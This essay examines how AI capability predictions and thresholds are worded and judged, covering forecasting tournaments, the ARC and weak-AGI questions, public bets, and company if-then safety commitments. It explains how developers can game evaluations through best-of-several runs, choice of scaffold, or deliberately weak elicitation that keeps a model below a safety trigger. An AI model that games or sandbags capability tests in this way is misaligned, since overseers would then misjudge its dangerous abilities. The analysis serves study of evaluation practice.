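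Ren and Khoja (2025) made the opposing forecast in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*. They gave a 60% chance that, by the end of November 2026, AI would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events when the humans worked without AI. AI could meet this standard by beating expert forecasters or by getting a lower Brier score than a well-regarded platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions. Ren and Khoja took Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that this would not happen for at least a decade, although Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has no date.

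The two sides compared AI with different groups of people. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind trained people at their best, working in teams and with software. Ren and Khoja compared AI with most trained people working unaided. Both sides would therefore be right if an AI beat the typical professional but lost to a good team. Neither side said how large a "meaningful" lead would be.

The best evidence comes from Metaculus. In its FutureEval tournaments, professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions about future events, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so the bots can't copy them. It then combines the forecasts of ten professionals, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus compares the two combined forecasts, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

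| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) published the last figure on 1 December, the day after Ren and Khoja's deadline. The gap between the professionals and the bots is tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This does not prove that they are equally good. The spring results, from 99 shared questions, were compatible with anything from a lead of nearly 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 points for the bots.

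The individual results look better for Ren and Khoja. In the summer, the best bot outscored six of the ten professionals, and so most of the trained humans in the contest. In the spring, the best bot had outscored only one. The professionals may also have had help from AI, which top forecasters now use in their research, whereas Ren and Khoja had specified people working without it. On the other hand, with 274 bots competing, the luckiest will look better than it is. The questions also went beyond geopolitics to business, sport and science. In the spring, the bots did best on numerical questions and were behind on yes-or-no questions, which are closer to Ren and Khoja's example, "say elections."

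An AI won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to humans and bots. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reported that this was the first such victory. Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.72. In the spring Cup, humans had finished first and second, and a bot third. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he publicly changed his mind in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still compares such tournaments to "exhibition results" and does not think they prove that AI is equal to human forecasters. He works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in the Cup, so his caution goes against his own interest.

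### Which comparison counts?

The fiercest argument is about ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute added that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

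Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within weeks with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the AI systems were racing against people who "left the track two years ago." Those people had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is strong, especially because Narayanan and Kapoor had mentioned teams. *Not So Fast* also dismisses some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, as really being data questions.

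Good Judgment also complains that AI systems can copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows them for some questions. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A system that repeats the price will look about as skilled as the market without forecasting anything. In August, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the prices they had been given in *The copier line*. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. This result counts against Ren and Khoja's second route, which required a lower Brier score than a platform's.

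By the end of November, the evidence did not show the breach that Ren and Khoja had expected. The best AI systems had roughly caught up with professional forecasters, and the best bot was ahead of six of the ten professionals, which a generous judge might count in its favor. But the professionals' combined forecast was still slightly ahead, and a statistical tie is not enough to "meaningfully outperform" them. Ren and Khoja had given their forecast only a 60% chance, so a miss gives them a Brier score of 0.36, which is poor but not disastrous.

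The null prediction has held so far, but a tie between AI and people is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was right. AI should catch up with people and then stop if they are already near the limit of predictability, and should overtake them if they are not. Both theories predict a tie at some point, so the tie has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Alexander expects a good idea of which theory is right within a year and a decisive answer within two.

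In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. The case against this view rests on a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals improve on naive guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

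Alexander's own estimates show how much depends on the word "meaningfully." Suppose a market is at 50% and the event is going to happen. He calculates, very roughly, that an AI at the limit of forecasting ability would on average assign a probability somewhere between 54% and 62%. He would find that exciting, but someone defending the null prediction could call a difference of four percentage points meaningless, and the prediction's wording would allow it.

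### Where the bars were wrong

Barnett's carelessness about the benchmarks was the easiest mistake to avoid. Cotra was too cautious about mathematics and roughly right about parties, weddings and films. In both lists, the thresholds AI met first were those with answers that can be checked by computer or against a marking scheme, while those that lasted involved dirty dishes, traffic or a hundred wedding guests.

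A null prediction with a precise threshold is easier to judge, but if Cotra is right that easily specified tasks are also easier for AI, it also tends to pick a task that AI masters early. Narayanan and Kapoor chose a less clearly defined ability, and their prediction has lasted longer, partly because it is harder to say what would refute it.

The forecasters also dealt with doubt at different stages. Barnett paid before he had formally lost, which cost him $500 or less on each bet and avoided an argument about technicalities. Cotra published her uncertain verdicts with her reasons, so readers who thought she had conceded the mathematics paper too soon could say so. Narayanan and Kapoor put their doubt into the prediction itself, through words like "meaningfully" and "particularly." That protects them if a bot succeeds by luck, but it means deciding what counts as a breach after the results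 are in.

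## Does strict or weak wording make a threshold easier to game?

People can game both kinds of wording. Strict wording fixes the test, score, conditions and judge, so anyone who wants a particular verdict looks for a gap in the rules or a clause that nobody has met. When the wording is weak, they argue about what the words mean, because it names an ability in general terms and leaves the verdict to a judge.

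How strictly a threshold is worded is separate from how hard it is to reach, though the two are easy to confuse. Barnett and Besiroglu's threshold of 90% on the MATH benchmark was strict but turned out to be easy to reach. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is just as strict and very hard. Weakly worded thresholds can also be hard, like "a Nobel-caliber discovery", or easy, like "a decent limerick". Replacing an easy test with a hard one doesn't make cheating harder, and stricter wording may leave the threshold just as likely to be crossed.

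### Who gains from a wrong verdict

A judge can declare a breach that has not happened or miss one that has, and each mistake benefits somebody.

| Who | Preferred verdict | How to exploit strict wording | How to exploit weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer advertising a model | Breach | Choose the scaffold, budget or run that reaches the score | Announce that the model has the ability |
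| A forecaster who bet on a breach | Breach | Find a reading of the rules that the result satisfies | Argue that the result is close enough |
| A sceptic | No breach | Point to the one clause still unmet | Reply that the system didn't really do it |
| A developer facing costly duties | No breach | Test with little elicitation | Decide that the evidence is not yet clear |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used weak wording when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. This meant no test could prove him wrong, yet OpenAI's AGI claim still made the headline.

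Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips Astra runs on, declared that AGI had arrived. He mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, the foundation behind one of the benchmarks OpenAI had cited, wrote that the evidence was not there yet (The Next Web, 2026).

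A company can want people to think its model has passed a famous threshold, because that helps sales, but want the same model judged to be below a trigger level in its safety policy, because crossing it may mean delay and expense. A company that writes its own threshold can also change the wording, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated AI research.

### A strict question that stays open

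In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters for a date. To count, a single unified software system must do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by talking to both, at the standard of a contest award called the Loebner Silver Prize
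- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

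The median forecast moved a long way, and then started to go backwards.

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |

Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported the early jump of about 25 years. The later medians come from Metaculus. In July 2023 the expected date was 30 months away. After 27 months it was still 24 months away, although AI had improved a great deal. If forecasters had been predicting general ability, that progress should have brought the date closer. More likely, they had realised that the verdict depended on a few clauses.

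Many people blame the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge for the threshold remaining unmet. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted the game as the only one of the four criteria still unmet in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). A trader on a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, had bet that the threshold would not be met because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

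However, Mollick's count wouldn't satisfy a strict judge, because the question requires a single system to meet every condition, and he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is also as hard for outsiders to check as Barnett and Besiroglu's ban on training with the MATH questions.

There is also disagreement about which clause is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge trying to expose a machine can change the questions when the machine improves, while an exam or an Atari game does not adapt this way.

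Forecasters on a companion question did not seem to think the game was especially hard. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gives the AI less than 30 minutes instead of 100 hours. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026, about a year and a half before the median for weakly general AI. The comparison is rough, because only 62 people had answered the companion question and about 1,700 had answered the main one. But it suggests the obstacle is getting one general system to do all four tasks under the stated conditions. AI companies have little commercial reason to spend 100 hours teaching a chatbot an old Atari game, and the main question has no rule for a task that nobody attempts.

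A sceptic can therefore truthfully say that Metaculus has not recognised even a "weakly general" AI, and most listeners will take this to describe what AI can do. The related market avoided the odd clauses by relying on whether "industry experts" agreed. One reader refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased.

### A breach that depended on the budget

Under strict wording, a threshold can also count as crossed too easily. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), created by the AI researcher François Chollet, is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) had a median forecast of July 2026, though only four people had forecast on that version. It resolved on 20 December 2024, about a year and a half before the median date.

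The system responsible was a preview of OpenAI's model o3. ARC Prize tested it at OpenAI's direction with two computing budgets, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024). o3 generated six samples per puzzle with the smaller budget and 1,024 with the larger, which used about 172 times as much computing.

| Puzzles | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
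| 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |

On each set, o3 passed 85% only with the larger budget. Each semi-private puzzle cost about $26 with the smaller budget and $4,560 with the larger one, at prices ARC Prize has since revised. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

ARC Prize limited entries on its public leaderboard to $10,000 of computing, so only o3's 75.7% score counted there. Its Grand Prize required an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. The o3 preview was not open-source and its highest-scoring run was not efficient, so the prize stayed unclaimed. On the same day, o3 therefore crossed Metaculus's 85% threshold but not ARC Prize's.

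Both decisions were right under their own rules. The Metaculus question was about when an AI would reach the score, and one had. But it misled anyone who read it as a forecast of when useful systems would have this ability, because OpenAI never sold the version that succeeded. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) tested the version OpenAI released the following April, which scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium setting. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for the result to count.

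In September 2026 the scaffold made an even bigger difference. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from the foundation, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a scaffold that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost $7,000 less. Even in that scaffold with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%.

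A prediction that no AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have failed with one scaffold and held with the other.

Both scaffolds can be defended as fair. The standard one treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The other is closer to what OpenAI's customers can use.

Comparing one model's harness score with another's standard-scaffold score is unfair, though. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) traces how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard scaffold. Constantin's own publication had printed the comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold, still a huge improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the 99.9%.

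### Leaving the verdict to judges

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose much weaker wording for a bet they made on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
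| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Both men have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charities. They therefore have less financial reason to dispute the verdict, though they still have reputations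 to protect.

Even if AI does all six of the easier tasks, it must also do two of the four hardest. Three of those depend on the phrases "Pulitzer-caliber", "Oscar-caliber" and "Nobel-caliber", so the outcome of the bet could depend on its vaguest words. A panel that both men agree on will judge the result, with "broad discretion" to consult anyone and take months to decide.

The judges must decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the terms set at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring to a task is allowed, but not a separate system for each. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, which deals with the problem of Montezuma's Revenge. But the judges may then have to rule on something no one has seen an AI do, and each side can argue plausibly about what would happen if somebody tried.

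The mathematics task is an example of weak wording that people tightened later. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed the original. Marcus and Brundage then published a softer version. The proofs may now rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in computer libraries of formal mathematics, or that the AI can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. They left that number "TBA". The AI must succeed on all 20 papers.

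The change narrowed the task but still required high reliability. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would get all twenty right only 36% of the time, and it would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance. The judges can still decide whether to forgive one failure.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in that verdict, and it is hard to check until the judges decide what counts as success. For mathematics, the verdict has become harder to defend since November, when, as Williams reported, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a form that a computer could check. However, producing one new proof is a different test from translating twenty published proofs into that form.

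The research company Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of his ten tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The tasks may be too hard for a test of AGI, but Marcus and Brundage had published the list twenty months before Astra appeared.

Forrester preferred its own definition from August 2025, which has three parts: self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. It judged that Astra was "just barely over the thresholds" for two of them and declared that AGI had arrived. It had also written that AGI at this first stage would carry out connected tasks over days, but its verdict does not cover that ability. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down first, but the criteria were loose, and Forrester itself decided whether Astra met them.

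### The fox, the llama and the red basketball

Scott Alexander's bet on AI pictures combined a precise list of prompts with a judge. In June 2022, image generators often muddled the parts of a scene, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that this would change within three years. Under the terms given in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a model would get five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, and produce ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right "in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

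Three months later Alexander claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won, because he thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had its staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the bell in the llama picture looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

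| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

A reader gave Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Disagreements over one or two prompts were enough to change the verdict, even though everyone compared the same pictures with the same sentences.

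Forecasters also had to predict how strictly the grader would judge. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the community gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, during 2023. No model did, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. On another platform, angry users insulted Chen. He was probably right to be strict, because the phrase "every particular" rules out an image in which a fox is only almost held.

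By June 2025 the result was no longer close. GPT-4o produced all five scenes at the first attempt, and Gwern only had to allow for a yellow tint when judging that the ball was red. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts. Alexander reported that GPT-4o still failed on a more complicated prompt about a fox with a newspaper and a raven. After the 2024 test, Surge AI had also asked how well the bet measured image understanding. The bet was reasonable, but it settled only whether AI could draw these five scenes, which is a narrower question than the argument behind it.

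### Repeated tries

The rule allowing ten pictures per prompt made Alexander's threshold much easier than it looks. Suppose a model gets a scene right only 10% of the time, and each picture is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so the model would pass at least three of the five prompts, and win the bet, 77% of the time. A model that is right 20% of the time would win 99% of the time. Both sides had agreed to ten pictures beforehand, so this was fair, but a threshold that doesn't fix the number of tries can be gamed by making more of them.

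Suppose a null prediction says that no AI will score 90% on a test of 100 questions, and a system has an 88% chance of answering each question correctly. Its average score will be 88, but by chance it will score 90 or more about one time in three. If its developer runs the test five times and publishes the best result, the chance that the published score breaches the threshold is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%.

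A developer who wants to avoid a breach can do the reverse. A system with a true rate of 92% will score below 90% about 18% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the worst result, that result will be below the threshold about 62% of the time.

These figures assume that every question is equally uncertain on every run. If the system always gets the same 88 questions right, repeating the test won't help. Real systems are somewhere in between, so five tries usually help less than these figures suggest.

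A longer test helps more than arguing about honesty, because it makes passing by chance less likely. With 1,000 questions, the 88% system reaches 90% only about 3% of the time, and the best of five runs gets there about 13% of the time. Taking many samples isn't necessarily cheating. o3 took 1,024 samples per puzzle, but it still had to submit answers without being told which samples were correct. Choosing the best run after seeing the scores uses information the system didn't have.

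### Testing an old model

Someone who wants a null prediction to survive can also test a weak system. Researchers often do this without meaning to, because a study takes months to publish and companies release models faster than that. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers evaluating language models that were published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

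For the 12,668 papers the researchers could place on the index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Its size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, and the researchers had to estimate the rest. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may be more careful in other ways, but the 10.45-point median could well be too high.

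Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% specified in the full text whether reasoning was switched on. In their hypothetical example, a study of a small, old model without tools or reasoning leads to the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it concludes that no current model can diagnose patients.

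Several modest handicaps can add up. If nine choices about the model and its settings each left it with 90% of its performance, and the effects were independent, the model would keep only 39% of its original performance. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that real effects overlap and can compensate for one another. They did not rerun the studies, so they cannot tell how many of the failures a newer model would have avoided. They do not accuse anyone of bad faith.

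### One prediction written two ways

Strict and weak wording fail in different ways, so a prediction can use one of each. Take the claim that "AI will not really understand a novel by the end of 2027", which resembles one of Marcus and Brundage's tasks. As it stands, a sceptic could reject any evidence with the word "really", and a developer could claim a breach with one clever book review. A paired version might read:

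> Under the strict clause, no AI system on public sale in December 2027 will correctly answer 90% of 1,000 short questions about twenty unpublished novels. Three literature teachers will write the questions and a fixed answer key, and keep both sealed until the test. Up to five developers may each enter one system for one run, using the scaffold they sell to customers, no internet access and at most $100 of computing per novel. Any system that passes must pass again on a second sealed set of the same size. Under the judged clause, three critics, whom both sides name before publishing this prediction, will read essays about five of the novels by any system that passes the strict clause and by members of adult reading groups, without knowing who wrote which. At least two of the three will not find the system's essays as perceptive as the readers'. Each system writes one essay per novel within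 the same budget, and the critics must publish their reasons within sixty days.

The second sealed set guards against lucky passes, which are more likely with five entrants, just as they are with five tries. If all five systems had a true rate of 88%, the chance that at least one passed the first set by luck would be about 13%, but the chance that one passed both would be well under 1%. A system will tend to get questions about the same novel right or wrong together, so the real risk is somewhat higher. The predictor can raise or lower the 90% threshold without changing any of these protections.

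A system must defeat both clauses to count as a breach. If it answers 93% of the questions but the critics find its essays shallow, the organisers report both results and do not declare a breach. This takes the sceptic's objection seriously without letting the sceptic decide the outcome. It is also more informative than a verdict like Cotra's "beaten in spirit".

Both sides pay for the test in advance, so it doesn't depend on a company having a commercial reason to take part, and the organisers can buy access to systems whose developers decline to enter. If nobody runs the test, the prediction is void and does not count as having held.

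## How does an if-then commitment turn a capability threshold into a rule?

An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y will be in place. It guides the company's choice between releasing a new model with extra safeguards, releasing it without them, and holding it back. The company has to make that choice even if nobody tests for the capability, whereas the two sides of a bet can call it off if nobody runs the test it depends on.

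Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the design in detail. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how well such promises work. He thought if-then commitments could appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect it soon would get safeguards soon, and those who think it is a long way off would expect the promise to require little more than some testing.

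### From tripwire to duty

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A capable enough model could fill that role for anyone who asked.

The company first chooses a trigger level, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, a model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%, and the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep knowledge of the subject.

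Next, the company needs tests. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would ask people like this to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that are difficult in similar ways. They could also have a human expert play the model's part in a chat, see where the advice helps most, and turn those moments into quick automated tests. The simplest option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, and most testing in 2024 was of this kind.

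The company also names the safeguards. In the example, even determined users must be reliably unable to get the advice from the model. Terrorists must also be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A "red team" can test the protections against users by trying to break them, and approve them only if it fails.

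Finally, the company says what it will do if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky thinks it should not release the model, or even store it, until they are. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests showed that a model was getting close to the threshold. But he would let a company drop its promise if a rival that has made no such promise were about to overtake it.

### The prediction inside a release

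A company that keeps an if-then commitment never releases a model with capability X unless safeguards Y are in place. So when it releases a model without Y, it is asserting that the model lacks X, which is a null prediction even if the company never writes it down as one.

Unlike a bet, this prediction has no end date. Users keep finding better prompts and building better scaffolds, so a model that couldn't do something at release may be able to do it a year later. A company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights it has published. Karnofsky sees a case for a separate promise never to publish the weights of a model that reaches the tripwire, though he leaves open whether the benefits of open models might sometimes outweigh the danger.

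A company can also avoid the prediction by putting the safeguards in place early, because it then no longer has to be sure that the model lacks the capability. However, strict safeguards can also block harmless requests from people such as chemistry students.

### Ruling a capability out

Most tests for dangerous capabilities are rule-out tests, which are deliberately easier than the dangerous task. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon should be able to answer exam questions on the science involved. A model that fails the exam probably could not give the guidance, but passing is only weak evidence that it could, because many students could pass too.

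A fail on the exam is much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability passes 98% of the time, and a model without it passes 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the 10% to about 0.6%, while a pass raises it only to about 15%.

This depends on good elicitation. Suppose careless prompting means that a model with the capability fails the test 20% of the time, and a model without it fails half the time. A failed test then leaves the probability that the model has the capability at about 4%, roughly seven times as high as in the earlier example, although the report to the company's managers might look the same. Karnofsky therefore wants experienced researchers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they can from the model. Models can also look more capable than they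 are by repeating answers they memorised in training, but that mistake only makes the company more cautious than necessary.

Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. Once every new model passes a test, the company has to find a harder one, argue from other evidence, or apply the safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a capability completely.

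### The margin between tests

A model can also gain a capability between one test and the next, so tests have to give warning before the model reaches the threshold. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in how well developers use it.

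Suppose a company tests its models every time effective compute grows fourfold, the interval in Anthropic's 2024 version. A model that just avoids setting off the alarm is a factor of six below the trigger level. By the next test, compute has grown fourfold, so the model is still a factor of 1.5 below it. If the company waited for tenfold growth, the model could pass the trigger level before the next test.

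The calculation depends on testers being able to tell how far a model is from a capability it doesn't have yet, and Anthropic found that it couldn't do this with confidence. In reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also finished a round of testing three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The 2024 policy dropped the fixed buffer and raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explained that rushed testing had interfered with better testing, which is plausible, but a longer interval also needs a bigger margin.

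Google DeepMind (2024) built its policy around "early warning evaluations", which it promised to run often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds alert thresholds, which should trigger if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When one triggers, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If it decides that the model is still far away, the response may include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was in the wrong place, but a company that moves it after every alert will eventually have no margin left before the critical level.

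### How three companies word their rules

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. The table describes version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is older. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a replacement was on the way.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
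|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Areas | Chemical and biological weapons; AI with unintended goals in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and AI with unintended goals |
| How it words a level | For known types of weapon: could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open up new ones | Critical: has the minimum abilities needed for severe harm by a foreseeable route. Tracked: a lower level, for significant harm |
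| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, on the advice of an internal safety group | The company's own governance bodies |
| What follows | Planned safeguards, with a promise of delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Safeguards until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |

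At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has reached a level. At OpenAI, according to the news site The Decoder, the safety group gives recommendations and management makes the final decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that policy, welcomes the new lower levels but calls the governance section thin.

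The companies differ more in what they promise to do next. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. A model that reached only a weapons threshold would not trigger either promise, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

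Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep promises a company would not follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, but Anthropic has now replaced the rules for most of its levels with plans.

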